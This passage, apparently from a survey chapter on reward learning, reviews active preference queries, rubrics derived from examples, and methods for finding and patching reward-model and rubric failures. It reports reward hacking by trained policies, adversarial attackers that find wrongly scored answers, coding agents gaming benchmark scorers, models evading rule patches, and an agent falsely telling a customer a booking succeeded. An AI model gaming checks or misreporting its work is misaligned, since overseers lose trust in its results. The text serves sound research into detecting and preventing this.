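The method can skip a question that matters if designers choose the wrong behaviours for calculating f. Suppose they include only stopping places in front of the face or at the mouth. Each behaviour then gets the same score from Closeness as from Forward, so the learner has no reason to ask about the back of the head. That question would still provide information gain because its answer separates the two rewards. To ask fewer questions without missing important ones, designers therefore need to know where people will use the reward.

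### Asking a designer to compare rewards

Inverse reward design infers what a designer wants from a single hand-written reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a series of questions. The algorithm offers a few reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in training.

In one example, Alice is designing a reward for a program that buys flights. She dislikes stops and overnight flights, but once she penalizes stops, the program picks a good $7 flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The algorithm then offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is as good as the $7 flight, but Alice's choice of the $8 flight reveals that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. Her original reward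 revealed only which flight she liked best, so it could not show this.

In simulations with 20 features, a learner that asked random questions with a few options made better choices in new environments than one that repeatedly asked for a pick from all 10,000 possible rewards. This advantage appeared after as few as five answers. Asking about all the rewards was more informative at first because it quickly identified the best behaviour in training, but after that the learner needed comparisons between worse options. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further.

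Mindermann and colleagues also tested a learner with the wrong hypothesis class. Some of the true rewards depended on combinations of features. A learner that assumed the reward was a simple weighted sum of features became confident but made poor choices in new environments. A learner that allowed for combinations did well, even though the rewards in its questions were still simple weighted sums. As in the original method, neither could learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. The designers in these tests were simulated, so it is unclear how well people would answer such questions.

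### Keeping a belief over a neural network

A neural reward model has thousands of weights or more. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make the belief manageable by allowing the weights to vary in only a few directions. They first train the network on a small set of comparisons and record how its weights change. From these changes they derive a matrix A, and then write the full weights θ as

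$$\theta = A z + \theta_*,$$

where θ* is the result of the initial training and z has only 200 numbers. The belief about z is a normal distribution. After each answer, the learner updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a method that approximates the model by a straight line near the current estimate. It needs only the latest answer, while the other methods in the comparison retrain on all the answers so far.

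The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between these layers alone. A full table of how those weights vary together would have over 16 million entries, while the table for z has 40,000.

With 60 questions on each of 12 simulated control tasks, the method predicted held-out answers at least as well, on average, as four alternatives. It was about five times as fast as training five separate models. Zhou and Biyik also compared criteria for choosing questions. Only information gain did at least as well as choosing at random with all five methods of estimating uncertainty. Shin and colleagues had found disagreement to be a more dependable criterion, so the better choice may depend on the tasks and models.

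The more accurate predictions did not clearly lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the rewards from all five methods performed similarly, about as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. The tasks came from the collection in which Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward often works, so policy performance may be a weak measure of reward quality. The held-out questions also came from the same recordings as the training questions, so they are a poor test for misidentification.

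Zhou and Biyik caution that a normal distribution has a single peak and suits only one person's preferences. When they used answers from many people, none of the methods predicted those answers well. They also do not know whether the approach would work for reward models as large as those built on modern language models.

### What better questions cannot fix

A question can only distinguish between rewards that the learner considers possible. If every model in an ensemble has learned Forward, they all prefer the spoon behind the head, and without disagreement the learner has no reason to ask the question that would expose the error. Restricting a network to 200 directions carries a similar risk, because the intended reward may lie outside them.

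The learner also needs behaviours to show when it asks for a preference. A learner that works from recordings cannot ask about the back of the head if none of the recorded behaviours reach it. A simulator can generate new behaviour, but only with the objects and hazards that someone has included in it.

Selection also makes the data unrepresentative. Suppose the spoon is behind the head in half the selected comparisons but in only 1% of comparisons in actual use. A reward model that is right 90% of the time behind the head and 60% in front would score 75% on the selected comparisons but only about 60% in use. Designers can avoid this error by measuring accuracy on a separate random sample. If the learner's model of people is correct, selection does not bias its belief, because Bayesian updating conditions on the question asked. But if no reward in the class is right, the choice of questions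 affects which one fits best, and the learner may lose accuracy on common behaviour by fitting unusual cases. Guarantees that assume random sampling do not directly apply to data chosen this way.

Bıyık and Sadigh prove a convergence result for a learner that asks questions in batches. Batches save waiting time and let several people answer at once, but the ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical. One of their remedies repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one. They prove that this method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy after b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. For batches of ten and ε = 0.1, that is 23 times as many. The bound is pessimistic because the proof counts only the best question in each batch.

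The theorem assumes that people answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for some weighted sum of the given features. It also assumes no errors from sampling the behaviours and weights, or from failing to find the highest-scoring question. Even if these assumptions hold, the result concerns only the volume removed, and a near-tie like the third spoon question removes half the volume while teaching the learner almost nothing.

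Ellis and colleagues' method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement in expected similarity, but only if questions have diminishing returns, meaning that earlier answers never make a later question more valuable. They acknowledge that the usual criteria for choosing questions do not have this property. They also say that information gain has no known guarantee of this kind.

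## Rubrics derived from examples

Language models can derive a rubric from preference comparisons or other labelled examples, and a language model acting as judge then applies it to new responses. Because a rubric states its criteria in words, a criterion that reflects a coincidence in the examples is easier to find than in a reward model. But the judge can introduce further errors by misapplying correct criteria.

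### From criteria to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical formula. Each criterion k has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for a desirable property and negative for a fault. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion describes the response and 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

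In an example adapted from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide. Suppose the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, 3 for explaining why, and −4 for recommending a dangerous procedure. A response that only mentions the limewater test result scores (9 + 4)/16 = 0.81. An empty response scores 4/16 = 0.25 because it recommends nothing dangerous.

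*EvoRubrics* (2026) instead divides the weighted sum by the total positive weight, which gives 0.75 and 0. For any one rubric, the two formulas rank responses in the same order because one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Neither formula can penalize a fault that the rubric does not list.

### Principles that reproduce people's choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) presents a method for turning preference comparisons into a constitution, a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the choices. For each comparison, a model proposes several principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A model then judges every comparison by each remaining principle, voting for one of the two responses or marking the principle as irrelevant.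 The algorithm discards principles that hinder reproducing the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

This test removes a principle that explains only the comparison it came from, but keeps one based on an accidental feature that many preferred responses share. The ranking can also place a weak principle that applies to almost every comparison above a more accurate one that applies to few. On one large set of comparisons, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of cases and matched people's choices in 57% of those. Its correct votes therefore outnumber its incorrect ones by about 14 per 100 comparisons. For a principle that is right 90% of the time but applies to only 15 comparisons in 100, the difference is 12.

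Some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues generated contained principles favouring verbose or redundant responses. The votes cannot show whether people chose these responses for their length or for something that tends to accompany it. The researchers acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that none reveals the annotators' reasons.

The researchers tested constitutions on held-out comparisons from AlpacaEval, a collection of human judgements. With the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, so they also reversed every label. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o matched 66% of the held-out reversed labels, against 27% without it. When they derived the constitution from 324 reversed comparisons and tested it on another 324, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles therefore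 carried information from the examples to new ones of the same kind.

Constitutions for particular people or groups transferred poorly to others, as one would expect if their preferences differ. But these experiments had no held-out data. In one, the researchers tried to explain why a group liked the model Mistral 7B, using 30 comparisons in which the group's members had preferred that model's response. The resulting constitutions favoured concise answers. Since every preferred response came from the same model, any habit of that model would also have fitted the data and could have entered the constitutions by accident.

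### Testing a criterion on one comparison

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Auto-Rubric. For each preference comparison, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the choice, and a judge uses them to pick a response. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. Criteria that reproduce the preference go into a pool.

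The check tests criteria only on the comparison they came from. If the better of two travel guides happens to mention museums, the criterion "mentions museums" reproduces the preference, so it enters the pool.

Auto-Rubric then compresses the pool by choosing a subset with a high coding rate, a measure of how much its members differ. It represents each criterion's meaning as a list of numbers, arranges the lists as the columns of a matrix E, and computes

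$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}\,E^{\top}E\right),$$

where n is the number of criteria and ε is 0.5. If each column has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The algorithm keeps adding the criterion with the largest gain until the gains become negligible.

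Compression removes repetition, but the formula does not use the preferences. It may favor a criterion about museums because it is unlike the others. In the last step, a language model groups the criteria under a few general headings, which may reduce the influence of an odd one.

Xie and colleagues derived one rubric from human preferences and another from comparisons scored by GPT-4, then tested both on four benchmarks that had supplied no examples. The process stopped after 70 comparisons and about 60 criteria. The table shows average accuracy, with a constitution from the method of Findeis and colleagues for comparison:

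| Judge | No rubric | Rubric from human preferences | Rubric from GPT-4's scores | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 87.8% |

The two sources of examples led to similar results, so the gains do not depend on the quirks of one dataset. However, much of the accuracy comes from the judges themselves, and part of the improvement may come from a general reminder of what makes a good answer. On RewardBench 2, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 75.6% without a rubric, 79.1% with criteria chosen at random from the pool and 82.3% with the compressed set. Checking revisions against the preference added only 0.3 points on this benchmark but 2.3 on RM-Bench.

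Xie and colleagues also used the rubric to label comparisons for training another model. That model's win rate against a reference model on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 54.2% to 57.0% when the evaluation controlled for style. For a model trained with a conventional reward model, controlling for style lowered the win rate from 55.1% to 50.3%. This suggests that the rubric relied less on length and formatting than the conventional reward model did.

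*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same cycle of proposing, checking and revising to image generation. It describes the check as only a weak safeguard against a model reinforcing its own biases. Its rubrics raised judges' agreement with human preferences by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

### Learning from a rubric's mistakes

A different approach keeps one rubric and revises it where it fails. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, do this with RubricForge, which uses records of AI agents handling customer-service requests. A program labels each record a success or a failure by checking the final database. The judge scores a few records with the current rubric, then a language model reads the ones the judge got wrong, with their true labels, and rewrites the rubric. RubricForge keeps the new version if it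 does at least as well as the best version so far on separate validation records.

With 85 training records and 26 validation records, the best rubric raised correct validation judgements from 17 to 20. On 62 held-out records, the judge was correct on 48 with this rubric and 45 with the generic starting rubric, a difference that could be due to chance. Both totals are below the 52 it would have got right by failing every run. With the best rubric, the judge passed 6 of the 52 failed runs, down from 9 with the generic one. It recognized only 2 of the 10 successes with either rubric.

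The final rubric had five criteria, and Quinn and colleagues removed each in turn. The judge passed one more failed run without the criterion on fulfilling the request, and one fewer without the criterion on error-free tool use. Removing any of the other three, which covered authentication, order verification and communication, changed none of the totals. Such a small test cannot show whether these three are accidental or would matter on other runs. The order verification criterion, for instance, counts repeated lookups as a sign of failure, which could penalize an agent whose customer first mistyped an order number.

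In one of the three newly caught failures, a booking tool reported that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge correctly failed the run but cited the authentication criterion, which is unrelated to payment. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the criterion behind it is sound.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also revises rubrics in rounds, but compares versions by their effect on the task and tries to discourage unnecessary criteria.

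*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou et al., 2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each research question. Experts compared pairs of reports on 5,651 questions, and the model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the preferred report higher. It also gets smaller rewards for the rubric's format and for its quality as rated by another model. The model writes the rubric from the question alone, so it can't pick out an accidental detail of one report, as Auto-Rubric's proposer can. It can still learn to reward a habit that preferred reports share.

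On held-out questions, the rubrics ranked 65.7% of pairs correctly, against 58.5% for rubrics from the same model before training and 48.8% for one general rubric written by people. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. A rubric's accuracy could exceed that figure, because the labels are majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy than a single expert's choice.

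### Judge errors and missing criteria

All these tests use existing responses. Reinforcement learning produces new ones that score highly, and Mahmoud and colleagues examined whether the resulting errors come from the judge or the rubric. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using existing rubrics that a language model had derived largely from reference answers. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. They compared both judges with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

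Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, therefore, most of the credit the model had learned to get from the weak judge was unearned. The judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained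 with the strong judge was still improving.

A judge's average error rate on ordinary responses does not predict this damage well. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that errors a policy can learn to trigger matter more than frequent random ones. In one experiment, reversing the rewards for a random 40% of questions only lowered final accuracy on a maths test from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

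Even with the strong judge, the trained model got worse in ways that the rubrics did not capture. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it compared medical answers using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubrics. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

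These two findings have different causes because the comparisons hold different things fixed:

| Comparison | Same in both | Different | What a disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge and panel, both with the rubric | Responses and rubric | Judge | An error in applying the specification |
| Panel with the rubric and panel without it | Responses and judges | Use of the rubric | A fault in the specification |

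A better judge can fix the disagreement in the first row without any change to the rubric. The disagreement in the second row would remain because the rubric is too weak, so even a perfect judge would give full credit to a long, partly false answer that meets every listed criterion. Panel members could share a bias in their overall judgements, but Quinn and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to favour verbose answers, so a bias toward the untrained model's shorter answers is not the obvious explanation.

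The contents of the rubrics suggest that they put too little weight on avoiding mistakes. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This is only a correlation, and the researchers trained one model per setting. But it resembles the problem with successful demonstrations, because good reference answers show what to include but contain few examples of what to avoid.

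Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to behave as if it had seen the rubric. In each run, the difference came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. It cannot directly reveal a missing criterion because it compares the policy with the rubric's existing criteria.

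### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had measured for reward models. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, whose criteria physicians wrote. On this test, the proxy score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, but the reference score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak.

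Their remedy removes a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to the same question face the same criteria at a given step, so their scores remain comparable. Testing always uses the full rubric. The table gives average reference scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Model size | Medicine: none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
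|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain is 7 points. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

The effect does not come from changing the average reward. Before the algorithm rescales the scores within each group of responses, let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's result on criterion k and the group's average result. If each criterion drops out independently, the response's expected lead over the group is $1-f$ times its lead under the full rubric, and the variance of that lead is

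$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both have an expected lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, therefore earns a less consistent reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. It is consistent with the result that giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

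Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together in only 12.5% of steps, and in the rest at least one still rewards the shortcut. In general, if each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the chance of dropping all $r$ copies is $f^r$. Dropping them as a group raises it to $f$. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording, which further improved the late reference scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

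Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. The highest reference score with half the criteria dropped was 69.8% in science and 31.5% in medicine, close to the 67.5% and 31.2% without dropout. A developer who can track the reference score would do better to stop at the peak than to continue with dropout. Dropout also cannot add a missing criterion, because every reduced rubric is part of the original.

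### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues try to fill such gaps as they appear. At each training step, their method pairs responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric does not yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria per question to the human-written rubric.

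They give a formal reason for doing this. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric, and $w_I$ contains the missing weights. The training gradient is the direction in which an update changes the policy. The difference between the gradients under the true reward, $g_U$, and under the rubric, $g_R$, satisfies

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1.$$

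If the missing criteria have a total weight of 6 and the method finds those worth 4, the bound falls by two-thirds. This assumes the new criteria are true ones with the right weights. An accidental criterion adds its own error, which the formula doesn't include.

The table compares models trained on general questions with fixed and growing rubrics. The growing version shown here used the original model for the paired responses:

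| Training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed rubrics written by a model | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus fixed general rules | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria added during training | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |

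Fixed human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjustment for length. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics reward adding content. Growing rubrics kept a gain of about three points after the same adjustment. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, a separately trained model scored 37.6% with growing rubrics and 36.2% with fixed ones.

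The added criteria are not grounded in human preferences, because the model that proposes them is given two responses without a label and judges which differences are improvements. One criterion penalizes any process that people couldn't reproduce without modern technology. That may suit a question about survival skills, but it would be absurd for most chemistry questions. *EvoRubrics* trains the rubric writer together with the policy, because fixed rubrics stop distinguishing between responses as the policy improves.

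### What a reader can correct

People can delete an accidental criterion only if they recognize it as wrong. The students who reviewed Daikon's invariants accepted many incorrect ones, and rubric criteria are often less precise than invariants. A criterion such as "well organized" may also seem harmless to someone reading the rubric and cause trouble only when a policy learns to satisfy it with headings and bullet points.

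A missing criterion is harder to notice because nothing written in the rubric is wrong. In the carbon dioxide example, Rezaei and colleagues point out that a rubric that asks only for limewater gives full marks to a response with an irrelevant remark about solubility. *RubricArmor* (2026), which uses adversarial responses to repair rubrics, describes an answer that gave a wrong account of convergence but earned full reward because the criterion for the definition was too vague.

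Reviewers can look for omissions in a rubric indirectly by adding up the weight given to criteria that forbid something or check factual accuracy. They can also have judges compare responses with and without the rubric, then read the cases where the verdicts differ. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria for the faults this reveals, but they have not tested whether this would make the trained model better than the untrained one.

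## Finding and patching failures of reward models and rubrics

Developers can find failures of a reward model or rubric by searching for behaviour that it scores wrongly. Reading a rubric rarely reveals a missing criterion, and a reward model has no written criteria to read. Developers label the behaviour they find, then either add it to the examples and refit the reward model or add a criterion against it to the rubric, and search again. This is the CEGIS loop with a search in place of the verifier.

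A verifier's counterexample is always an error, but an answer with a high score may simply be good. Recognizing a wrong score requires some knowledge of quality that the specification lacks, and a tool with all of this knowledge could serve as the specification. Current methods therefore rely on indirect signs that a score is wrong. Even correct labels may not be enough, since 50 rounds of new, correctly labelled comparisons did not repair Tien and colleagues' reward model.

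### Steering a model towards wrongly scored answers

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), labels each answer according to which of two language models wrote it. Answers from a model trained on people's preferences count as good, and answers from a model trained on the same preferences reversed count as bad. REFORM uses the reward model to steer both language models towards answers that the reward model will score wrongly.

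A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM takes the tokens that the first model considers most likely at each step and picks the token t that minimizes

$$r(x, y, t) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y).$$

r is the reward for question x and the partial answer y followed by token t, π is the probability the language model gives t, and α sets the importance of fluency. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens.) Suppose α is 1 and three tokens would bring the reward to 2, 0.5 and −1, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 1%. The totals are 2.5, 1.7 and 3.6. REFORM picks the second token because it has the lowest total; it lowers the reward but still reads naturally. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM picks tokens that raise the reward and are likely under the second model.

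Pathmanathan and Huang applied this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the pairs the reward model already ranked most confidently. Earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence training. If a new good answer scored below the pair's rejected answer, or a new bad answer scored above the preferred one, they added a comparison with the correct label. Each pair can yield two new comparisons, and the training sets grew by 10%. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the old and new comparisons.

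The researchers tested the new reward models by padding the preferred answers, misspelling harmful words in them, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, the models' accuracy fell less than that of ordinary reward models, although capitalizing harmful words was an exception. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a loss of at most nine pairs out of 512. The researchers had to retrain on all the data. When they tried to save computing time by training the existing reward model further on only the new comparisons, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

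REFORM cannot find failures in answers that its language models are unlikely to write. It also cannot check its own labels. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, and REFORM's "good" answer is a rambling, misspelt refusal. The reward model scored this refusal −3.6, against 0.7 for an answer that suggested dirt or cat litter. Scoring the refusal lower is an error if the only aim is to avoid harm, but the patch also teaches the reward model to favour garbled text. Because REFORM's language models learn from the same comparisons as the reward model, a bias in those comparisons is likely to affect the labels too.

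### Two reward models that disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, take disagreement between reward models as the sign of a wrong score. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. For an answer y to question x, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

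R₁ is the target of the attack, and R₂ is a second reward model. T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the question, and C is a penalty large enough that the reward in the second line is always lower than in the first. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12 because two reward models can also disagree about the quality of good answers. With equal weights, only 16% of attacks produced a clearly bad answer with an above-average score, compared with 93% for the full method.

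The attacker succeeded against three leading reward models of the time. People agreed that its highly scored answers were worse than the alternatives in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One reward model favoured answers that repeated the question, another did not penalise nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

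This search is designed to find faults that only one of the reward models has. Like choosing questions by disagreement, it misses shortcuts that both models have learned. Small disagreements are also uninformative. The correlation between disagreement and the reference score was −0.05 for ordinary answers, compared with −0.70 for the attacker's answers.

To patch the targeted reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary answer beats an attacker's answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, although their best reference score rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 comparisons made the policies worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the attacker's answers resemble one another.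 Patches can cause overfitting because they are also a small and unrepresentative set of examples.

Ordinary training took 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, 224 in total. Each round of Adv-RM also trains an attacker and a new reward model, which together take about another 224 GPU-hours, so two rounds triple the total to 672.

### Attacking a rubric before training on it

Patching a rubric means adding a criterion. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RRI, a system in which a language model writes medical tasks and their rubrics without human examples. Before another model trains on a task, RRI tests the rubric with two answers. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an exploit, an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same language model also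 writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A judge scores both, and the rubric passes if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, where 1 is the score for meeting every positive criterion and no negative one.

If the rubric fails, a language model proposes new criteria and the judge checks each against the honest answer and the exploit. RRI keeps a criterion that awards points only if the honest answer alone meets it, and one that deducts points only if the exploit alone meets it. It adopts a revision only if a fresh attack gains a smaller lead than before. RRI allows two rounds of repair, then trains on the task whether or not the rubric has passed.

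One task was to write a teaching summary about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. The exploit earned all 19 points on the rubric and the honest answer earned about 9, for scores of 1.00 and 0.47. RRI then added a criterion worth 6 points that only the honest answer met. Out of 25 points, the exploit scored 0.76 and the honest answer 0.60, so the exploit still led, but by 0.16 instead of 0.53.

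The original rubric gave credit for mentioning why a missed backward displacement of the bone matters. The new criterion requires the answer to report that roughly 30% of such dislocations compress structures in the chest. It denies the points to an answer that only names the topic, but also to one that explains the danger correctly without giving the figure. Because the rule for keeping a criterion compares only two answers, it can also keep one that rewards an accidental detail of the honest answer.

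In one run, RRI repaired the rubrics for 2,796 tasks where the adversary had beaten the rubric before training. The exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Honest answers won on 33% of the tasks after the repairs, up from 0.1%, but only 22% reached the required margin of 0.20. Some of the improvement comes from selection, because RRI discards any revision that does worse against a fresh attack.

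RRI also repairs rubrics during training. It looks for cases where the trained model's highest-scoring answer loses to another of its answers when a judge compares them without the rubric. After RRI first repaired these rubrics, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Dai and colleagues regard this as useful because each new exploit gives the next round something to fix.

The repairs improved the trained model, but most of its gain came from letting the system rewrite its instructions for generating tasks and rubrics. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, a model trained on generated tasks with no revision scored 0.424. Rewriting the instructions raised the score to 0.506. Adding the adversary and its repairs raised it to 0.533, so they contributed 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained.

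Dai and colleagues also sorted 12,147 exploits from several runs by cause. In a third of them, the answer contained false or unsafe statements that no criterion penalized. Another 29% depended on vague wording, and at most 1% on a missing criterion that would have awarded points. Yet 81% of the criteria that RRI accepted in the run above award points instead of deducting them. Some of these repair the rubric by making a vague requirement specific. Others may score the honest answer above the exploit but leave the exploit's false statements unpenalized.

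### Patches that hold and patches that fail

A patch overfits if it blocks only the failure that prompted it, and generalizes if it also blocks related failures that nobody has found yet. Recent experiments have found evidence of both.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs both a reward model and the policy trained on its scores. A language model composes harmful requests by combining topics, personas, goals and tactics from lists. It also writes one harmful and one safe answer to each request, as a labelled pair for testing the reward model. A judge checks the policy's own answers. When a combination exposes a failure, ARES samples it and similar ones more often. ARES repairs the reward model first, because a policy trained on faulty scores would learn the same faults again.

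In the first round, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure, compared with 4.3% in a second round against the repaired system. Other tests suggest that the patches generalized beyond the examples used to make them. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95% after repair with 4,000 examples from ARES, and to 88% after the same repair with 10,800 general safety comparisons. But the search covers only single requests that can be built from its lists, and its labels depend on the accuracy of its judge, so the 4.3% is weak evidence about long conversations or other kinds of attack.

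The programs that score AI agents on benchmarks are specifications too. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent search ten popular benchmarks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It reached nearly perfect scores on nine. Another coding agent then patched the scoring programs. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when the search ran again, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

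The researchers continued with the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked best. Within three rounds, the search could no longer exploit any task in WebArena, which tests website use, or OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. In the other two, it could exploit fewer than 10% of tasks. All four benchmarks already kept the agent well separated from the program that scores it. When the agent and the scoring program share an environment, the agent can interfere with its own evaluation in many ways, and patching one leaves the others open.

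*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that loopholes can keep appearing through many rounds of patching. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to score well in simulations of regulated activities, such as buying airline tickets or using credit cards. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it to the model's instructions. In five simulations that ran for 100 rounds, the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each and kept finding new ones. Many of the rules addressed a strategy's wording or visible results rather than its mechanism. Later strategies complied with the text of the rules but often worked the same way.

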